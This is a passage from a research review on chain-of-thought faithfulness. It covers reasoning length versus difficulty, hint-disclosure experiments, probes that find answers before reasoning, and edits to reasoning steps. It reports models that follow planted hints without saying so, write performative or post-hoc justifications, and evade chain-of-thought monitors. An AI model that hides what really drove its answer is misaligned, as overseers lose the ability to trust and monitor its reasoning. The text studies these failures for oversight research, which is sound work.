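Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. The model solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four without using many tokens. It used the most tokens, and did worst, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, and the model did write more on harder puzzles when difficulty is measured by how tightly the rules constrain the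 solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still struggled from about eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation there.

A sudden collapse in accuracy does not need a sudden change in the reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time:

five disks: 0.99³¹ ≈ 73%

eight disks: 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8%

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a version of the Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels, which prevents models from reciting a memorised solution. It finds that an accumulation of small random errors fits the collapse in accuracy. This does not explain the drop in thinking tokens.

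Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that a model's familiarity with a puzzle affects its accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing. They suspect that the larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models saw few of them in training. This might explain the difference in accuracy, but they did not test whether rarer puzzles also get longer reasoning.

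### The same tests on 2026 models

Newer models still fail when these puzzles get large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four (the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping). Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve the answers. All six models now have successors, so these results are weak evidence of the sizes at which the best current models fail.

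Reasoning has also become shorter as mathematics problems get harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems into four levels of difficulty, from those models can solve to those far beyond them. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 79,100 to 54,800, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 31,300 to 19,900. The models also switched strategy more often per thousand tokens on the harder problems, which suggests that they dropped each approach sooner. A habit of abbreviating long lists of moves seems unlikely to explain the shorter reasoning on these problems.

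Together with the competition results, this suggests that reasoning gets longer as problems get harder, while they are within or near a model's reach, and gets shorter once they are well beyond it. Difficulty alone would not produce that drop, so something in the model must respond differently to hard problems and hopeless ones. We can't tell from these token counts whether the model is estimating its chance of success or following a pattern learned in training.

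### What the extra tokens contain

A longer chain may contain more computation, more checking or more repetition. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these by cutting correct chains short. They kept only the first step of a chain, ended the thinking block and asked the model for the answer. They then tried the first two steps, and so on, until the model answered correctly. They counted everything after that point as redundant.

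Across four reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, between 61% and 93% of the reasoning steps were redundant. The share was lower on harder problems, but it was still between 46% and 85% at the top difficulty level of MATH500. The number of steps needed also grew with difficulty. For DeepSeek-R1, it averaged 1.6 at the easiest level and 5.1 at the third of the five levels. Harder problems therefore seem to produce more useful reasoning, although much of the chain is still redundant.

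The redundancy figures probably overstate how much work is wasted, because a model whose chain is cut short may finish the problem internally or in its visible reply. GPT-4o-mini, which had not written the chains, could do without only 31% to 60% of the steps when answering from the same openings. The procedure never tested an empty chain, so we can't tell which problems needed no written reasoning.

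Another way to separate difficulty from length is to adjust for length and see whether difficulty still makes a difference. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) does this for reasoning models and matched conventional models, measuring how direct a path their activations take as they write. After the adjustment, how direct the path was still correlated with difficulty. The reasoning models differed most clearly from the conventional ones on competitive programming. Harder problems evidently change more than the token count, although this correlation can't show what causes the change.

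*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) most clearly separates the effect of input size from the effect of needing to reason. It tested GPT-5.2 on simple tasks with inputs of increasing size. The model failed at some tasks, such as deciding whether most of the bits in a list are ones, when it could not reason in writing. When it could, its reasoning on these tasks grew in proportion to the length of the input. It could do other tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, almost perfectly without written reasoning. When it was allowed to reason on those, it wrote no more for long lists than for short ones.

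GPT-5.2 wrote more where written reasoning was necessary, at least on these small artificial tasks. Problem size does not explain this contrast, because it grew in both tasks. Familiarity does not easily explain it either, because a long list is presumably about as unusual in one task as in the other, though nobody outside OpenAI can check how often the model was trained on each task.

Training can also remove the link between difficulty and length. *m2sv* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model became more accurate after fine-tuning on the paper's map questions, but then wrote nearly the same amount on easy and hard questions.

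## Whether models say what influenced their answer

Researchers have to know what decided a model's answer to test whether its written reasoning leaves that out, so they usually plant a hint themselves.

Young did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest day, and the model correctly answers B, Jupiter. Young then repeats the question with a hint towards a random wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor of astronomy "believes the answer is (C)", Saturn. If the model stays with B or moves to D, Young excludes the case. If it switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and another language model reads the chain of thought to judge whether it relied on the hint.

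The professor's influence counts as undisclosed if, for example, the chain of thought contains an argument that Saturn spins faster than Jupiter because it is less dense, with no mention of the professor. It counts as disclosed if the chain includes Jupiter's rotation period of about ten hours, the professor's disagreement, and a decision to defer to the professor.

disclosure rate = switched answers that credit the hint ÷ all switched answers

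Young collected 10,276 switched answers. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters explained little of the difference.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. Young also scored the answers by searching for phrases such as "the professor said", and used a panel of three models only when the search found nothing. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The tested models nearly always mentioned the professor, but by the stricter judge's standard, their answers often didn't show that they had relied on the professor's opinion.

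Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. By the stricter judge, models disclosed 35.5% of hints about their own supposed earlier answer and 79.4% of hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Each question had the same wrong answer under every hint, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference. Young suggests that training to flag wrongdoing may have made models more likely to mention the unauthorised access. However, the ranking of hint types depends on how disclosure is measured. The professor hint has the second-lowest rate under the stricter judge and the highest under the phrase search.

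The method also works only if models follow the planted hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier Claude models did, and in some settings hardly at all, which leaves few answers that changed because of a hint to study.

### Hard questions and hard hints

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the hint experiment on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of switched answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, probably in part because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of disclosure. Both models disclosed the hint less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, with relative drops of 44% for Claude and 32% for DeepSeek-R1. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) likewise reports that unfaithful reasoning becomes more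 common as tasks get harder.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They gave Google's Gemini models GPQA questions with either a simple or a complex hint. The simple hint was the letter of a wrong answer, inside a tag in the data around the question. The complex hint was a rule that the model had to work out. One such rule, which Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, reused, numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by 4:

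X + D = 23 + 3 = 26

26 mod 4 = 2, which is C

The Gemini models often followed the simple hint without saying so. With the complex hint, they chose the planted answer barely more often than with no hint. When they did follow the complex hint, they usually wrote out the calculation.

So difficulty appears to reduce disclosure in one study and increase it in the other. But Chen and Benton's team varied the difficulty of the question, while Emmons and Jenner's team varied the difficulty of using the hint:

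| | Hint gives the letter | Hint takes computation |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions (MMLU) | More disclosure | Neither team tested this |
| Harder questions (GPQA) | Less disclosure | Little following, mostly disclosed |

The two findings are therefore compatible. Copying a letter takes no more work on a hard question than on an easy one, so a harder question doesn't force the model to mention the hint. But working out (X + D) mod 4 may take more steps than a model can manage in one pass through its layers, in which case it has to write the steps out.

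This explains why hard questions need not increase disclosure, but not why they reduce it. Models may disclose more on easy questions because they can solve more of them by themselves, and then have to explain why they are abandoning their own result. On a hard question, a model may have no result to abandon. This idea fits a finding by Cornish and Rogers (2025), cited in *Lie to Me*, that on logic puzzles DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. But MMLU covers 57 subjects and GPQA covers only science, so difficulty may not be the only reason disclosure falls.

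### The same test on eleven models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the Gemini experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A model may follow a hint only because it doesn't know the answer, so they gave each model only questions it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved how often the model followed complex hints but barely changed how often it followed simple ones.

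They measured undisclosed following as an excess over a baseline:

excess = share of questions where the model follows the hint without disclosing it − share where it picks the same option with no hint

If a model picks C on 4% of questions with no hint, and follows a hint towards C without mentioning it on 20%, the excess is 0.16. With simple hints, the excess was positive for all 11 models, ranging from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, although it received a different kind of complex hint.

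A lower excess could mean that models disclosed more or only that they followed the hint less, and in most models both happened. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always showed the calculation.

Dhoot and colleagues note that they can't tell whether models ignored complex hints because they could not solve them or because they were less inclined to use them. Their data make the first explanation less likely, because nearly every model solved nearly every hint when it could write out its reasoning.

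The judge also applied a different standard of disclosure to each kind of hint, looking for a reference to the supplied answer if the hint was simple and for the calculation if it was complex. A model that worked out "26 mod 4 = 2" and then defended C purely on scientific grounds would count as having disclosed the hint, even though it never gave the hint as its reason. The more generous standard for complex hints may explain some of the difference between the two kinds.

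### Disclosure that the model did not need

If models write out the calculation only because they have to, disclosure should disappear when they can do it silently. To test this, Dhoot and colleagues measured how much a model needs written reasoning to solve the hint, rather than to answer the question. They call this necessity and express it as a fraction, so a gain of 70 percentage points is a necessity of 0.70.

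There were five kinds of hint, each at three levels of difficulty: the letter sums, multiplications of long numbers, small logic puzzles, lookups in a scrambled list, and formulas that the model had to apply repeatedly. Necessity varied between models. For multiplication, it was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 and between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5, while most of the other models needed to write the multiplication out. Most models solved the logic puzzles immediately, but GPT-OSS-120B could not.

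The intended difficulty levels poorly predicted whether models needed written reasoning. In most models, accuracy without it was about the same on all three levels of a family. For multiplication, this may be partly because the hint requires only the product's remainder after dividing by 4, as with 381 × 350. That remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, so longer numbers need not take more work.

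Whether a model needed to write out its reasoning to use a hint did not predict whether it disclosed the hint. Models followed hints without disclosing them at a rate of at most 0.30 for every combination of model and hint family, including those where the model could have solved the hint silently. Much of the disclosure therefore seems to reflect a tendency to disclose rather than a need to reason in writing. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that post-training instilled this tendency, though they did not test this for complex hints. The evidence against a link between need and disclosure is also fairly weak, because models followed complex hints so rarely that the rates are imprecise.

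The comparison with simple hints supports the same conclusion. Neither a printed letter nor an easy logic puzzle requires written reasoning, yet GPT-5.5 often followed the printed letter without saying so, while all the models rarely followed the puzzles without disclosing it. A habit of showing working on calculations would produce this difference, and could also explain how the models replied when asked for bare answers.

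Training can change disclosure while the questions stay fixed. Dhoot and colleagues gave the simple hint to successive versions of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, using the same 100 questions from MMLU-Pro:

| Stage of OLMo-3 | Followed the hint | Undisclosed, among those |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example responses | 19% | 43% |
| After training on preferred responses | 15% | 57% |
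| After reinforcement learning | 10% | 51% |

The undisclosed shares are corrected for the baseline. After the first of these stages, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed the conflict and openly gave in to the planted answer ("I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why"). After training on preferred responses, it was more likely to construct a new argument for the planted answer and present it as its own. The change between the last two stages was not statistically significant.

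Even here, the label "undisclosed" is imprecise. In 76% of the final model's undisclosed cases, the chain of thought mentioned some part of the planted data, often a made-up success rate next to the answer, but did not credit the answer itself.

### Suggestions that a model can check

A small student project in 2026 tested whether models are more likely to acknowledge hints when the question needs written reasoning. It used GSM8K problems, where written reasoning helps a lot, and recall questions from CommonsenseQA and the non-mathematical part of MMLU, where it helps little. Each prompt included a misleading remark from the user, such as "I already worked this out and got 342" or "I think the answer is C", and a request to check it.

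| | Switched, GSM8K | Switched, recall | Disclosed, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 of 500 | 53 of 1,200 | 27 of 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 11 of 500 | 210 of 1,200 | 108 of 210 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 500 | 489 of 1,200 | 1 of 489 |

The models almost never followed the suggestion on GSM8K. The three models switched only thirteen answers in total, too few to show whether disclosure was higher or lower there. Anyone who repeats the design will probably have the same problem, because it needs models to follow the suggestion on questions where they tend not to.

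The project found that models resisted the suggestion when they had to reason, but the GSM8K questions that required reasoning also let the model check the suggestion. A model can check "342" by doing the sum, but it has no similar way to check "C" on a recall question. Either property could explain the resistance, and only a design that varies the two separately could distinguish their effects.

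Readers can also detect an unstated influence more easily when the answer can be checked against the reasoning. If the reasoning works out 35 but the model answers 5, the reader has good reason to suspect an outside influence, even if the model never mentions one. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared the written reasoning with the final answer. On GSM8K maths problems, the two disagreed in 79% of the cases where the model had relied on a hint and 4% of the cases where it had not. On commonsense questions, the figures were 26% and 7%.

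### Necessary reasoning with an undisclosed influence

Unlike the complex hints, many real influences require no computation of their own, even when the question does. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied such a case, without a planted hint, in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. To measure the influence of one detail, such as the patient's sex, they sampled at least a thousand chains of thought from the full record and a thousand from the record without the sentence containing that detail.

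Suppose the model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of attempts with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it. At least a fifth of the correct answers then depended on that detail:

(0.50 − 0.40) ÷ 0.50 = 20%

The analysis included only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis if forced to answer before writing its reasoning, so it could not have settled on that diagnosis beforehand. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never used either detail in their reasoning, though some restated it along with the rest of the record.

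Bürger and colleagues tested whether a detail such as the patient's sex affected only the model's final choice from a shortlist. They took chains of reasoning written without the detail, stopped each where the model's preferred answer became stable, and added the detail at that point. Adding it this late produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, which changed with the patient's sex but didn't discuss it.

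The complex hints probably differ from a patient's sex because a model has to spend several steps only on computing (X + D) mod 4, whereas a patient's sex can slightly alter many steps that are about hormone levels. Bürger and colleagues suggest that models reliably disclose an influence once it needs enough consecutive steps of its own, but they have not tested how many are enough. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

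### Is an omission unfaithful or only incomplete?

No chain of thought could list every detail that affected the probability of an answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to hint experiments for this reason. They argue that a chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few paragraphs, so it can omit the hint and still describe part of what the model did. On this view, the omission shows that the account is incomplete, not that it is false.

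*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes a similar position. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a full account of the model's reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava tested the objection by giving models more chances to mention the hint. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. Their measure, faithful@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* such responses mentions the hint. With the professor hint and 16 responses, it was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but below 0.5 for two small Llama models. As *k* increased, it hardly rose for hints in the question's metadata or for black squares marking the suggested option. In the larger Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, it rose for all three kinds of hint.

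They conclude that much of the silence about the professor is incompleteness, because a model with something to hide would not reveal it after a few more attempts. But faithful@*k* has to rise if single responses mention the hint at all. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, 16 responses give

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

If each response has a 0.1% chance, the figure is only 1.6%, which would look flat on a graph. The contrast between the professor and the black squares might therefore reflect only a difference in how often a single response mentions each.

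The judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the responses it marked as disclosing the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real disclosures. One wrongly marked response among 16 is enough to count as success, so the judge's errors could raise the measure as well as lower it.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the objection better. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that a model had written under the professor hint and put them after the original question, without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely even when they used only chains that never mentioned the professor. Those chains carried some of the hint's influence, so they were not just justifications for an answer the model had already chosen. Tests that alter the written steps also suggest that some of these chains affected the answer.

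For someone reading a single response, the distinction matters less, because either kind of omission hides why the model chose its answer.

### Rules that models follow but cannot state

Models may also leave out an influence because they cannot describe it. Researchers tested this in early 2026 by training two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, to do tasks without written reasoning and then asking them to explain what they had done. One task was an invented board game on a 4-by-4 grid. Each player has one piece, which can capture only when it moves from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a chequerboard pattern. The models had to learn the rules only from examples of good moves.

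The models learned to choose better moves in this game and in chess puzzles, but their explanations did not improve to match. They typically made up rules, for example that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. Both models could explain a simpler task, sorting numbers into increasing order, though not reliably, and they may have been guessing because increasing order is the most obvious rule. In another task, adding numbers from a table, the trained models often stated the rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before training.

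The researchers trained both models on the board game again, this time using reinforcement learning and letting them reason freely in writing before each move. Both models learned to play without learning to state the rules. GPT-OSS-20B continued to write that it did not know them.

These models had no evident reason to hide the rules of a board game, so it seems more likely that they were unable to state them. The very narrow training may have caused some of this inability, since after long training on chess the models became worse at explaining anything about the game. The results therefore may not apply to what a model learns in broader training.

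Models can report some simpler things they have learned. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. In a separate conversation, the models' estimates of those weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the fine-tuning scored close to zero, so common sense about what people prefer can't explain the result. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), training can improve this kind of self-report. Reporting how much an attribute such as price mattered may be easier than reconstructing a sequence of steps, and the models may have learned a fact about their own preferences rather than observing how they made each choice.

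When a model doesn't mention a printed hint, it probably could have. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, mentioned most such hints in its thinking block. It is more plausible that models were unable to mention the influence of the patient's sex in the thyroid records, because it changed the diagnosis without being a step in the reasoning.

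## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

A model can write several paragraphs of reasoning when it already has its answer. If this happens often, the difficulty of the problem can't be the only reason models write out their reasoning. Researchers test for it by making the model answer partway through its reasoning, looking for the answer in its activations, and altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

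### Cutting the reasoning short

The standard tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected chains of thought, averaging four sentences, from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the whole chain, the later sentences didn't change it.

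In a second test, another model introduced a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an invented people owned a TV, and 24% of those owned at least four. After the other model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The first two columns below show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain:

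| | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake | Gain from written reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On ARC Easy, the model almost always had its final answer before it wrote anything. On AQuA, the full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, it changed many answers without making them more accurate, so an unsettled answer does not mean that the model needed to write out its reasoning.

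These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Lanham and colleagues gave models of several sizes addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Answers with and without a chain of thought matched more often on easier problems and for larger models. How early the answer is settled therefore seems to depend on how hard the problem is for that model.

Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written also depends on how the model was trained. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model, mostly on questions where written reasoning helps little. Conventional models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 25% of cases, and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning did so in 24%. Distilled models, which are smaller models fine-tuned on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1,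 did so in 65%.

An unchanged answer does not show that the reasoning did nothing, because the model may have considered an alternative and rejected it. So Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. In conventional models, this probability mostly stayed flat, except on the difficult science questions in GPQA. In distilled models, it often jumped at the last step. In QwQ-32B, it changed even when the answer stayed the same.

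### Looking for the answer inside the model

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what a model seems to know at each point in its reasoning with what its text reveals. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. At each point in the thinking block, they tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

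- An *attention probe* predicts the answer from the activations at all the tokens so far. It learns during training which tokens to give the most weight.
- For a forced answer, the researchers end the thinking block at that point and make the model choose a letter.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the question and the text so far. It names the option that the model seems to favour, or replies "N/A" if the text does not yet favour one.

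The attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A simpler probe that used one token at a time scored 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%, close to chance, which suggests that the original attention probe extracted an answer present in the activations rather than computing one itself.

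On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe at first gave the highest probability to an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's estimate switched to another answer.

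To measure how common this is, they compared how fast the probe and the monitor improve as the reasoning goes on:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 during the reasoning, and the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so performativity is their difference, 0.50. Most of the monitor's improvement came from the text revealing an answer that the probe could already find. If both improve at the same rate, performativity is zero.

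| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B often had their answer early on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its activations at about the same rate as from its text. GPT-OSS-120B's result on GPQA-Diamond fell between these two patterns.

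However, a score near zero does not mean the text reveals everything. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score zero, because the slopes would be equal. The monitor may also lag partly because it was instructed to reply "N/A" when in doubt and to treat discussion of the options as neutral.

GPQA-Diamond questions are harder than MMLU-Redux questions and usually take several steps, while MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall. A model may settle on an answer early in MMLU-Redux because the questions are easy for it, or because it either remembers a fact or doesn't. Hard recall questions would help to distinguish these explanations, but Boppana and colleagues did not analyse those questions separately.

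Their comparison of model sizes is better evidence that difficulty matters, because it uses the same questions for every model. They trained probes on four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At the start of the reasoning, the probes generally predicted the final answer more accurately for larger models. For the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. However, results for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were similar, and most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed, perhaps because their training was unstable.

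Forced answers are also less reliable in small distilled models. Boppana and colleagues suspect that these models answer badly when made to stop thinking abruptly. This could inflate the share of answers that changed in distilled models (65%), since some of the initial answers may have been poor estimates of what the model would have said.

Much of the reasoning text comes after a probe can predict the answer. If DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it would use 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and keep 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence would save half the tokens and keep 97% of its accuracy.

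### Backtracking and confidence

Models seem to write "wait" and "let me reconsider" less often when they are sure of the answer, which suggests that the later text is not only for show. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark each place where a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from beginning to end. These responses had 2.0 marked places per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

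The turns were about twice as common when the model's internal confidence was low or unsteady. This is a weaker pattern than the abstract's claim that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Models still wrote a fair number of them when their confidence was high and steady, and some of those may be habit.

The timing is less clear. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider soon after a jump in the probe's estimate as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-120B, the reconsiderations seemed to come before the jumps. The results also changed with the number of steps counted as "soon after".

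### Whether a readable answer is a settled one

A probe might find an answer before the model has decided on it. Just before a model writes "Carol", its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that name, even if it is about to rule Carol out as the answer.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written, using artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They chose points where the model was about to name a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time. The second was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final answer could be predicted well only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18%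 sixteen tokens before to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

The answers to these puzzles were probably not settled before the reasoning was written, because the models needed that reasoning to solve them. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it answered directly, but got 51% right with written reasoning.

The same test gave the opposite result for Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its thinking mode on, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. This experiment is closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, because it combines a reasoning model, MMLU and a probe that uses all the text so far. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't say what reversed the result. The "New World Order" example also counts against the objection. The probe's confidence in B did not change while DeepSeek-R1 discussed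 each option in turn, whereas a probe that detected the next mention would have switched from one option to another.

Arithmetic shows that a model can settle part of a problem before it writes and the rest while it writes. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

Calculating B takes one step and calculating A takes two. Before the model began its chain of thought, probes could read the value of B with 99.7% accuracy, but the value of A with only 54.7%. During the chain, accuracy reached 100% for both. The pattern was similar in most of the other models tested.

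When a problem needed only one calculation, such as A = 1 + B with B = 2, the final answer was readable 99.6% of the time before the model began its reasoning. The model still wrote out its working. The three worked examples in the prompt explain this better than the problem's difficulty does.

Kudo and colleagues tested whether the model uses the early value by inserting the activations from a problem with B = 2 + 3 into one with B = 2 + 4. In all 2,000 test problems, the model then gave the answer to the first problem. But when they also made the model write "B = 2 + 4" in its chain, it always gave the answer that matched the text. The early value affected the answer only by affecting what the model wrote.

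Steering experiments on larger decisions also suggest that early answers affect the final answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer before the chain of thought was written, and that steering along the probe's direction could change that answer.

The reasoning that came next sometimes relied on false claims that supported the new answer, and sometimes on true claims that did not imply it. Often the claims were false and did not imply the answer either.

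Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for a model's decision whether to call an external tool. In some cases, a probe could detect the decision before the model generated its first reasoning token. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the reversed decision instead of contradicting it.

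### Changing a step and making the model continue

Researchers can also test whether the text matters by putting an error in it, but the result depends on what happens to the rest of the chain. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5-3B complete worked solutions to GSM8K problems, with errors in the final third. Accuracy fell by 76 points when that third included a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 points when Garcia removed the line. The model was mostly copying the stated answer. This tendency was strong in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 32 billion.

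Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoid this problem by deleting everything after the error. They started with questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, cut the text there and made the model continue. For example, they might change "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" to 7 apples and a total of 12. The model can then do one of three things:

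- ignore the change and continue with 8 apples
- point out the error ("Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7") and correct it
- continue with 12 apples and get the wrong answer.

They sorted 21,238 continuations in this way, partly with a language model as judge. The judge's division between ignoring and correcting an error varied greatly with the wording of its instructions, so the share of wrong answers is the more reliable measure. For Gemma, it rose from 3.9% to 40.9% as accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 86.5% on GSM8K to 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard:

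| Wrong after an altered step | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations that two people checked, the shares for Gemma were 0%, 15% and 24%, which still rise in the same order.

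Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning on hard tasks but not on easy ones. The GSM8K result does not show that the answer was independent of the reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues made models answer GSM8K problems without written working, the median open-weight model got only 25.9% right. Garcia also found that the answer was fixed early in less than 5% of cases on GSM8K. Gemma could probably ignore a wrong step because the question was still in its context and it could recompute 5 + 3. A model that can repair any single step may still need to write its working.

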